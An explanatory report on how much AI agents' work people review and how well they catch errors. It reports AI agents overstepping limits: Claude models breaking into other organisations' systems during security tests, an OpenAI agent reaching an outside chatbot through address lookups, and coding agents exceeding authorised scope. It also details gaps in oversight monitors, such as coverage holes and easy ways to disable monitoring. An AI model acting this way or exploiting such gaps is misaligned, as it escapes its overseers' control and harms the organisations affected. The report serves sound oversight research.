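Public software projects show the scale of AI work but not how much of it people review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code produces 2.6 million commits a week on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, or 4.5% of all public commits there. A commit is a saved set of changes that its author can publish without anyone else reading them, and many hobby projects have no second person to ask. The 2.6 million commits could be the denominator for coverage, but the number of them that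 people reviewed is missing.

The Next Web also reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. This implies that at least some changes still wait for human review. It doesn't show how carefully reviewers read them, and a long queue gives reviewers a reason to hurry.

### Safety review inside AI companies

Engineers who review an agent's code usually want to know whether it works. Other people at AI companies look for signs that the company's own agents have evaded a restriction or sabotaged research. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the usual arrangement. An AI monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted and flags suspicious ones. Human reviewers then examine the flagged activity and decide what to do. As far as GovAI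 knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about how they do this.

The best-known estimate of how much these reviewers see comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, wanted the share of Anthropic's internal transcripts that people review. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, so they worked it out from three figures that the company does report:

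- People manually review about 50 transcripts a week, according to Anthropic's risk report of August 2026.
- The AI monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week.
- The monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand.

The flag rate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes public metrics. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company released them on 17 September, days after its chief executive called on AI developers to coordinate a slowdown.

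Dividing the number of flags by the flag rate gives the total:

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week

Dividing the 50 reviewed transcripts by each total gives the coverage:

50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%

50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005%

Out of every million transcripts, the monitor flags one or two thousand, and people review at most one. All three inputs are rounded, and they come from documents published about a month apart. If one of them covers a wider set of agents than the others, the estimate is inaccurate. Even if the true share of transcripts that people review were ten times as high, it would be no more than 0.001%.

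The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to an ai.rud.is blog post (2026) about the August risk report, monitoring did not cover all agent use at the company, and there were simple ways to disable it. People could not find problems in unmonitored transcripts through this process, because those transcripts would never be flagged for review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later expansion of this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

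The 50 transcripts are those left after the monitor has flagged 100,000 and further software has filtered and summarised them, so they are not a random sample. This selection helps reviewers find the kinds of bad behaviour that the monitor recognises but, like any review of flagged items, can't be used to estimate how common other kinds are.

People review about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and software filters out the rest. GovAI points out that a later filter can discard a transcript the monitor correctly flagged. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how often the filters pass those attacks on to a person.

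Pistillo and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' transcripts for review, based on the company's March 2026 account of how it monitors those agents. That is 10 to 200 times the Anthropic estimate, but the difference doesn't show that OpenAI is that much more careful. OpenAI's figure covers only coding agents and counts cases escalated for review, whereas Anthropic's counts transcripts that people reviewed after several rounds of filtering. The companies may also divide an agent's work into transcripts differently, which would change the totals used to calculate these percentages.

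Both estimates depend on what the companies chose to disclose. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor metrics such as its flag rate, which would let them check the inputs.

### A user's presence and a safety team's reading

The 73% and the 0.0001% can both be right. The 73% is the share of tool calls by customers' agents in which a person appears to be involved, usually because that person is using the agent. The 0.0001% is the share of transcripts of Anthropic's own agents that dedicated safety reviewers examine. If an Anthropic engineer approved each of an agent's forty tool calls, a count of human involvement would include all forty, but the safety reviewers' total would include the session only if it were one of the 50 they received that week.

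Pistillo and colleagues summarise their finding as people reviewing less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, but other figures in the same paper suggest that people are more involved in agents' work than this wording implies. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. They also cite its estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, which means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise it, correct its course and approve the output. Anthropic found that Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any category of this work it measured. By the company's account, people still approve results in the most automated work it measured, even though its safety reviewers see almost none of the transcripts.

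Approving results does not replace safety review. An engineer who accepts a working program may never learn that the agent bypassed an access restriction to finish it, and she sees only her own sessions. A safety reviewer can compare many sessions and may recognise a pattern, but rarely knows the task as well as the engineer. A company could check the results of most of its AI work and review almost none of it for safety, or the reverse, so an average of the two rates would be meaningless.

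AI systems can produce more text than any staff could read. OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them full-time. A computer verified the solution, so nobody had to read the transcripts to confirm the mathematics, but this check did not cover what else the agents did.

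### Contractor chats and incident searches

Companies have also used automated tools to read other large collections of records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave about 50,000 contractors access to models with the filters against bioweapons questions switched off. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging, so the roughly 133 million exchanges never entered the usual review. Anthropic later used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to read messages the contractors had sent. At one minute per exchange, people would have needed about 1,100 working years to read all 133 million.

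A search of this kind can examine every selected record and still miss incidents in records that were not selected. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by having an AI agent scan about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company used an agent because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search overlooked another set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across that set in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the full search at roughly 481 million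 transcripts.

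## How can one tell whether reviewers are paying attention?

Users of Claude Code approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and by August Anthropic was reporting 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work.

Anthropic suspects, based on the 97% approval rate, that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it adds that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The figure for plans shows that users do say no when they object to something, but plans give them more to object to. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, while she has little reason to reject a request to run the shop's tests. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, since users may have become careless or the agent may have proposed fewer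 bad commands.

### Why an approval rate is ambiguous

A reviewer's rejections include faulty items, which she was right to reject, and sound ones, which she wasn't. The overall rate is

rejection rate = *b*·*h* + (1 − *b*)·*f*

where *b* is the share of items that are faulty, *h* is the detection rate, and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. Suppose 3% of an agent's commands are faulty. Three very different reviewers would then all reject 3% of them:

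| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every fault and nothing else | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Rejects at random | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Misses every fault | 0% | 3.1% | 3% |

An approval rate of 97% fits all three, so it can't show on its own whether people are reading the prompts.

The rejection rate is more useful once someone has separately measured the fault rate, *b*. The detection rate can't exceed the rejection rate divided by *b*, because every caught fault is a rejection. If an audit finds that 10% of commands are faulty and users reject only 3%, they are catching at most 30% of the faults. Ghanem (2026) recommends this comparison in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual article on AI systems that write, defend and test software. He argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing.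 The comparison can expose bad review but can't confirm good review, since a reviewer whose rejection rate matches the fault rate may still be rejecting the wrong items.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for rejecting

A reviewer can miss a fault because she can't tell it from sound work, or because she has doubts but wants more evidence before she says no. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each item looks suspicious to some degree. Faulty items tend to look more suspicious than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds her threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

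*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a distance on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the average faulty item and the average sound one, in units of their spread. It is zero for someone who rejects at random, because *h* and *f* are then equal. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, and a high value means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before rejecting anything.

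Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of faults and rejects 10% of sound items, while another catches 30% and rejects 1%. Their sensitivities are similar, at about 2.1 and 1.8, but their thresholds for rejecting an item differ much more, at 0.2 and 1.4. If the second reviewer lowered his threshold until he also rejected 10% of sound items, he would catch about 70% of faults. About 40 of the 50 percentage points between their catch rates therefore come from his reluctance to reject, so persuading him to act on his doubts would help more than training him to recognise faults.

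With a lower threshold, a reviewer also stops more sound commands. Among 1,000 commands of which 30 are faulty, the first reviewer catches 24 faults but also stops 97 sound commands. Her colleague catches 9 faults and stops about 10 sound commands.

Whether the extra 15 faults are worth 87 more interruptions depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, includes the standard rule for the best threshold. A reviewer should reject an item when its appearance is at least β times as likely for a faulty item as for a sound one, where

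β = (share of sound items ÷ share of faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The harm from each error includes the lost benefit of the right decision. With 3% faulty items and equal harm from both errors, β is about 32, so the reviewer should approve many mildly odd commands. If a missed fault does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, β falls to about 0.3, and she should reject even some commands that look more like sound commands than faulty ones. The paper uses this rule to define calibrated trust. People rely on AI too much when they accept more than the stakes justify, and are too suspicious when they reject more than the stakes justify.

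The AI monitor in Claude Code shows how misleading a detection rate can be by itself. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower model reconsiders whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone caught 93.4% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With the second step, the monitor caught only 83% of dangerous actions but blocked just 0.4% of harmless ones. Its sensitivity (d′) rose from about 2.9 to 3.6 because the slower model was good at recognising harmless actions. The detection rates are rough, since they are based on only 52 real dangerous actions.

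Reviewers may catch more faults because their judgment has improved or because they have become more suspicious of everything, and the detection rate alone cannot distinguish the two. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, describes two possible effects of a long record of an AI's working steps. A convincing record could make errors harder to recognise, which would lower sensitivity, or it could give the overseer more to doubt, leading it to reject more work, both faulty and correct.

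If a reviewer catches all five faults in a small test, *z*(*h*) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of faults, which turns five out of five into 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Each answer also provides more information if reviewers say how sure they are. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition with 814 volunteers, had people rate pairs of photographs from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same person). One set of answers was then enough to calculate sensitivity at six thresholds. In this study, how well people detected false matches depended on the algorithm that supplied them and on its security settings. A company should therefore measure detection again when it changes its AI model, even if the reviewers stay the same.

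### Review time and independent verdicts

Calculating a detection rate requires someone to know which items were faulty. Companies often don't, so they look for indirect signs of attention.

Review time is the easiest measure to collect. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, and watching the length of the queue. He thinks a decision should not depend on individual approval if it leaves less time than a competent person needs. But a long review is not necessarily a careful one, and reviewers who know that their manager tracks the time can easily make their reviews longer.

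Having reviewers record a verdict before they see the AI's is more informative than looking only at their final decisions. Suppose a loan officer does this for 200 applications, disagrees with the AI on 20, and then adopts its answer in all 20 cases. Her final decisions would agree perfectly with the AI's, but her earlier verdicts show that she did examine the applications and gave way whenever she disagreed. Judging whether she was right to give way would also require data on how the loans turned out.

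Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to think first. A coding agent usually produces work rather than a verdict, so there is less to hide from the reviewer. His closest equivalent is to have engineers review security-sensitive code before reading the agent's explanation.

### Double review and later defects

A company can also give the same items to two people who don't see each other's conclusions. The overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. If each finds 70 faults and 53 of them were found by both, the estimated total is 70 × 70 ÷ 53, or about 92. Together they found 87, so they seem to have missed about 5.

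The estimate assumes that missing a fault is independent for the two reviewers, and it usually isn't, because some faults are hard for everyone. Ghanem takes this point from research on software reliability, including an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. The chance that two checks both miss a fault is

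chance both miss = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two tend to miss the same faults. Suppose there are really 100 faults, half of them easy and half hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each misses 30% overall, so independence would leave 9 faults undetected. In fact both miss 13. These reviewers would produce exactly the overlap above, so the estimate of 5 remaining faults would be far too low. Pairing people with different skills should help, since they are less likely to find the same faults hard.

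Other defects emerge only after review. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and record what kind of human review each item received, what defects were found and when, and how severe they were. If reviewers found 30 defects in a set of changes and 10 more emerged after release, the reviewers caught at most 75% of the defects, because others may still be undiscovered.

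Defect rates are hard to compare between levels of review because companies usually send their riskiest work to their most careful reviewers, so closely reviewed changes may have more defects than changes that nobody read. Assigning the level of review at random within each risk category would remove this problem, but not others. Chan and colleagues note that people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, that much work is partly human and partly AI-generated, and that existing checks may find human errors more easily than AI ones. They rate this metric as the most laborious of their oversight metrics for companies to collect.

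### Planting known errors

The company can measure the detection rate without waiting for real defects by seeding errors and calculating the share that reviewers reject. It also needs their verdicts on sound items, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

US airports have long done this. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of passengers' real bags. Managers check each screener's results monthly, and anyone who scores below a target percentage has to take more training. The images also keep screeners attentive and familiar with items they rarely see. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American clinical laboratories face a similar requirement. Alongside real patients' samples, they must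 process samples whose results are known to the examiners but not to the laboratory, or face sanctions.

The airport programme also shows how such tests can go wrong. The TSA replaces images that nearly everyone spots and reconsiders those that people often miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. Changing the images can therefore change the score even if screeners perform the same. The TSA had also switched the system off on some new X-ray machines because of incompatible software, and nearly 14% of airports reported no results in the 2013 fiscal year. GAO did not publish the scores because it judged the data too unreliable and too sensitive.

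The TSA also runs covert tests, in which people carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. These test the search of the bag and the passenger as well as the reading of the X-ray. The tests need auditing too, since the TSA found deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015, according to a 2019 GAO report.

For AI work, the choice of which faults to plant matters most. An engineer will probably plant the kinds of mistakes that people make, and reviewers may recognise those more easily than the agent's own. To check for this, Ghanem suggests dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the agent's real faults by their miss rate on faults from another source. If they miss 40% of the agent's faults and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the seeded test makes their review look better than it is. Chan and colleagues suggest telling an AI system to sabotage work in an isolated copy of the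 company's systems, then measuring how much of the sabotage its oversight catches. This test covers faults that an AI has tried to hide, but an isolated copy is less realistic than the company's daily work.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect errors in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they think they are being tested. In an experiment with planted commands, Anthropic tried to limit this effect by not telling participants which behaviour it was measuring, though they knew they were being evaluated. The effect matters less for a company that plants errors all year round, because any extra alertness becomes part of its normal review.

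Planting many errors also makes faults more common, and people tend to miss rare targets. The formula for the best threshold suggests one reason. If one item in 1,000 is faulty, a reviewer should demand about 20 times as much evidence before rejecting it as she would if one in 50 were faulty. Even a fully attentive reviewer will therefore let a larger share of faults through when faults are rare. If a company plants an error in every fiftieth item, it measures how people perform when faults are fairly common. Planting one in every 1,000 is more realistic but slow. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. Narrowing it to between 74% and 85% takes 200 planted errors, which means 200,000 items.

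The timing of misses helps to tell inattention from ignorance. If a reviewer catches most planted errors in the morning but few by late afternoon, she still knows what a dangerous command looks like, so inattention is the more likely cause. A reviewer who misses the same kind of error all day, even with plenty of time, probably needs training or a different job.

### Effective coverage

A high detection rate does little good if the faults never reach a reviewer. Effective coverage combines the two by measuring the share of all faulty items that people both review and catch:

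effective coverage = share of all faults that are among the reviewed items × detection rate

Suppose 200 of the 40,000 tool calls in the developer's company are faulty. If tired staff review every call and catch 15% of the faults, they stop 30 of the 200, so effective coverage is 15%. Now suppose they review only 2,000 calls (5%) that were selected because they look risky. If these calls contain 60% of the faults and the staff, with more time for each call, catch 80% of those, they stop 96. Effective coverage rises to 48%, although oversight coverage falls from 100% to 5%.

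Both the selection and the closer attention contribute. Reviewing a random 5% at an 80% detection rate would catch 4% of all faults, and reviewing the risky 5% at 15% detection would catch 9%. At 80% detection, the selection has to contain at least 19% of the faults to catch more than reviewing everything at 15% detection.

It is hard to know what share of the faults the selection contains. To estimate it, the company has to examine a random sample of the calls it skipped. In this example only 80 of those 38,000 calls are faulty, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two faults, too few for a precise estimate. It is also an assumption that people review more carefully when they have less to review. Ghanem expects selective review to catch more than individual approval when the volume is high, but he presents this as a hypothesis that would fail if people who approve every action kept their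 detection rate as the volume grew.

### Misses and delays across the whole process

In AI companies, a flaw usually has to get past an AI monitor and then human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole process by planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers. The end-to-end miss rate is the share of these flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. It includes flaws in places the monitor doesn't cover, which a test of the monitor alone would leave out.

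The definition needs to specify whether the miss rate includes flaws that the monitor flags but reviewers dismiss. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws and its monitor flags 80. Reviewers correctly reject 60 of those and dismiss the other 20 as harmless, and nobody notices the 20 that the monitor missed. Read literally, the definition counts only the 20 flaws that escaped both the monitor and the reviewers, which gives a miss rate of 20%. Including the 20 that reviewers dismissed gives 40%, which fits the stated aim of including human failures.

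No company has published such a test of its human reviewers. Apollo Research has planted attacks to test the AI monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. But Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the human stage of its process, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

Catching a flaw also helps less if the response is slow. The same paper proposes a second measure, time-to-review-and-patch, which adds up the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from there to a fix. Its example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.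 The total was up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, and about nine-tenths of it came after the review began, so a company that tracked only how quickly people respond to flags would have missed most of the delay.

The delay could grow sharply in an emergency. People at Anthropic review 50 transcripts a week, and at that rate 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years to clear. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staff could presumably work faster in a crisis, but doubt that this would be enough. They suggest that governments treat a lengthening delay as a warning. The measure covers only what the monitor flags, so a company whose monitor detects only obvious faults could report short delays while missing most other faults.

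## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

In experiments with known faults, people have caught between about 14% and 60% of them. One of the lowest rates comes from the task closest to the developer's own, approving a coding agent's commands.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in August 2026, it reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor had recruited them for a coding study, and they answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its AI monitor on the same commands.

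The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the monitor blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reported that the monitor alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6. Subtraction shows that both stopped 137 and that neither stopped about 10% of the commands.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
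| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the monitor would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the monitor allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their misses had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, not 6.

Detection also fell during the session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the command's timing was random, the earlier prompts probably caused the decline. But Anthropic does not explain how it chose the timing, and people who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

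With so many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, but the figure may not apply to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they perhaps had less idea of what a command would destroy. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed, so they also had less reason to read it carefully than a developer whose own customer database is at risk. On the other hand, the testers knew they were in a test and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made detection easier than in daily work.

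The comparison with the monitor is weaker evidence than the finding about people. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and a monitor built to block destructive commands should do well on obvious ones. The company also didn't publish false alarm rates for the monitor or the human reviewers in this experiment.

The experiment supports the claim that people who click through prompts on someone else's project miss most dangerous commands. It provides little evidence about an engineer who studies each command before running it on her own servers. Anthropic wrote in its March description of auto mode that switching would be "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his blog that making people click "OK" every few steps would not keep them safe, but pointed out that the monitor would still have let 11% of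 the commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in users' work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, including only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. Anthropic found harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level it tested.

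Unlike the experiment, these are real projects with real stakes. But the comparison can't establish that auto mode prevented the harm, partly because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm, and the filter flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The true difference could also be larger than the one Anthropic found. Anthropic did not publish the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so readers can't correct for this.

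The grading could also favour auto mode, because the grader and the monitor are both AI models and may miss the same kinds of harm. If so, the monitor in auto mode would already have blocked much of the harm that the grader can recognise, and the grader would overlook much of the rest. In manual sessions, the harm that the grader can recognise would still be there to count.

Finally, users chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic had advised against using it to replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice approved actions by hand where a mistake could reach a severity of 7. To determine the cause, Anthropic would have to randomly assign sessions to the two modes and grade a random sample of all sessions, preferably with graders who don't know which mode each session used.

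### The same monitor on ambiguous requests

The monitor's 89% depends on the commands in the test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine software operations, such as cleaning up old files. Each request had a clear purpose but didn't specify how far the agent could go. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). Some actions were of kinds that the monitor does not examine, but even among the 160 actions it did evaluate, it missed 70% of the excessive ones and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

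Anthropic's planted commands were obviously dangerous. In the stress test, an ordinary-looking action could be wrong only because it exceeded what the user had meant to authorise, and the request did not state that limit. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's earlier 17% miss rate to the different workload, and do not consider the two results contradictory.

A retest in November supports this explanation. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on a newer version of Claude Code and on two competing products. Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). With so few actions, the researchers could not show that the monitor distinguished unauthorised actions from authorised ones. When they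 submitted the 24 unauthorised actions again, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that weren't in the user's request or in anything the agent had retrieved. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the monitor approved. Yang and colleagues then stated the permitted scope in each request. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%.

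A developer who asks for a clean-up knows which files she meant, even if she didn't write it down, so she may recognise a mistake that a monitor could not infer. Anthropic's experiment could not measure this role for human review. Both stress tests evaluated monitors, not people, so they don't show how often developers would catch such mistakes.

### An everyday assistant that does too much

People did much better in an experiment with plain descriptions of everyday actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

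The 34 participants who decided on every action stopped 60% of the excessive actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Human review improved the result here. Without it, all seven excessive actions would have gone ahead, whereas the average participant prevented about four of them and wrongly blocked fewer than one necessary action.

Inattention does not explain all of the 40% of overreaching actions that participants approved. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome. Only seven allowed it to announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, participants stopped 68% of the overreaching actions.

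Yan also tested whether people do better when a model handles the easy cases. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. The participants stopped 54% of the overreaching actions. Seeing fewer prompts did not improve decisions, although a session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter.

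Before the day began, another 35 participants wrote standing rules for categories such as spending and deletion. They stopped only 40% of the overreach. Most of their rules required the assistant to get their approval first, and they usually gave it. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment ended, so the comparison with the other groups is somewhat less reliable.

### Code, diagnoses and documents

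Programmers can also accept working code that contains a security flaw. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions with AI assistants in which only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed at once that the generated code let any user edit another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack the participant had not considered. The remaining twelve either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. Two out of 14 is about 14%, but with so few participants the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 40%. This is also the share of people who caught something, so it can't be compared directly with the share of faults caught.

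In medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were simulated and consisted of a category, so the experiment measures how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how they review a language model's text.

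The radiologists' results compare good advice with bad advice but don't show how accurate the radiologists were without any. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included this comparison. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice.

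*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar problem with real model output. Physicians attempted a diagnosis, saw a language model's response and tried again. If the response was biased, their second answer was often no better than the first, and sometimes it was worse. Showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not remove the effect. Biased responses clearly increased the odds of failing to improve, but the size of the increase is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from sixfold to nearly six-thousandfold.

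*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people judge AI-generated answers with the source document alone, with passages a search tool had retrieved from it, or with a language model's explanation. Both kinds of help made people faster, and they remained confident. But the model's explanations made them rely more on the answers and become worse at spotting incorrect ones. The study suggests sending people to the whole document when the check is complex.

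People can still contribute when AI systems check one another. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a human working with several AI agents in three real experiments. Errors that the human caught but had not introduced made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense but rarely made the repair. The percentages exclude errors that nobody noticed, so the human's detection rate across all errors must be lower than they might suggest.

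### Why reviewers miss errors

Among possible causes of missed errors, rarity has the best evidence from controlled experiments. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often the target appeared among the items people labeled. As targets became more common, people missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. In one version of the experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets.

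Combining several people's judgments usually reduced misses, but not in that condition. A majority vote makes detection worse when each reviewer is more likely than not to miss the fault. If each of three independent reviewers misses a fault 30% of the time, a majority of them will miss it about 22% of the time. If each misses it 60% of the time, a majority will miss it about 65% of the time.

The rarity of errors may explain part of the difference between Anthropic's 14% and Yan's 60%. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, while seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study went too far. But the studies also differed in their participants, the faults shown and the wording of the prompts. Rarity can't be the main problem for the radiologists, who accepted many wrong suggestions even though 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

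Habituation means that people respond less to a prompt after seeing many like it. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with habituation, but also with tiredness or boredom. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. These are self-reports. Isolating the effect of time pressure would require giving some reviewers less time than others to examine the same faults.

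Some approval prompts don't contain enough information for even an attentive reader to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Yan's participants read descriptions of consequences, which may have helped them, but that study did not test the same actions with technical prompts.

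Fluent wording plausibly makes reviewers less vigilant, but this is less well tested. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which people took a chatbot's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of whether fluency makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The fact-checking study varied whether people saw a model's explanation, which changed both the content and the style of what they read. A direct test would present the same wrong answer in fluent and in awkward prose.

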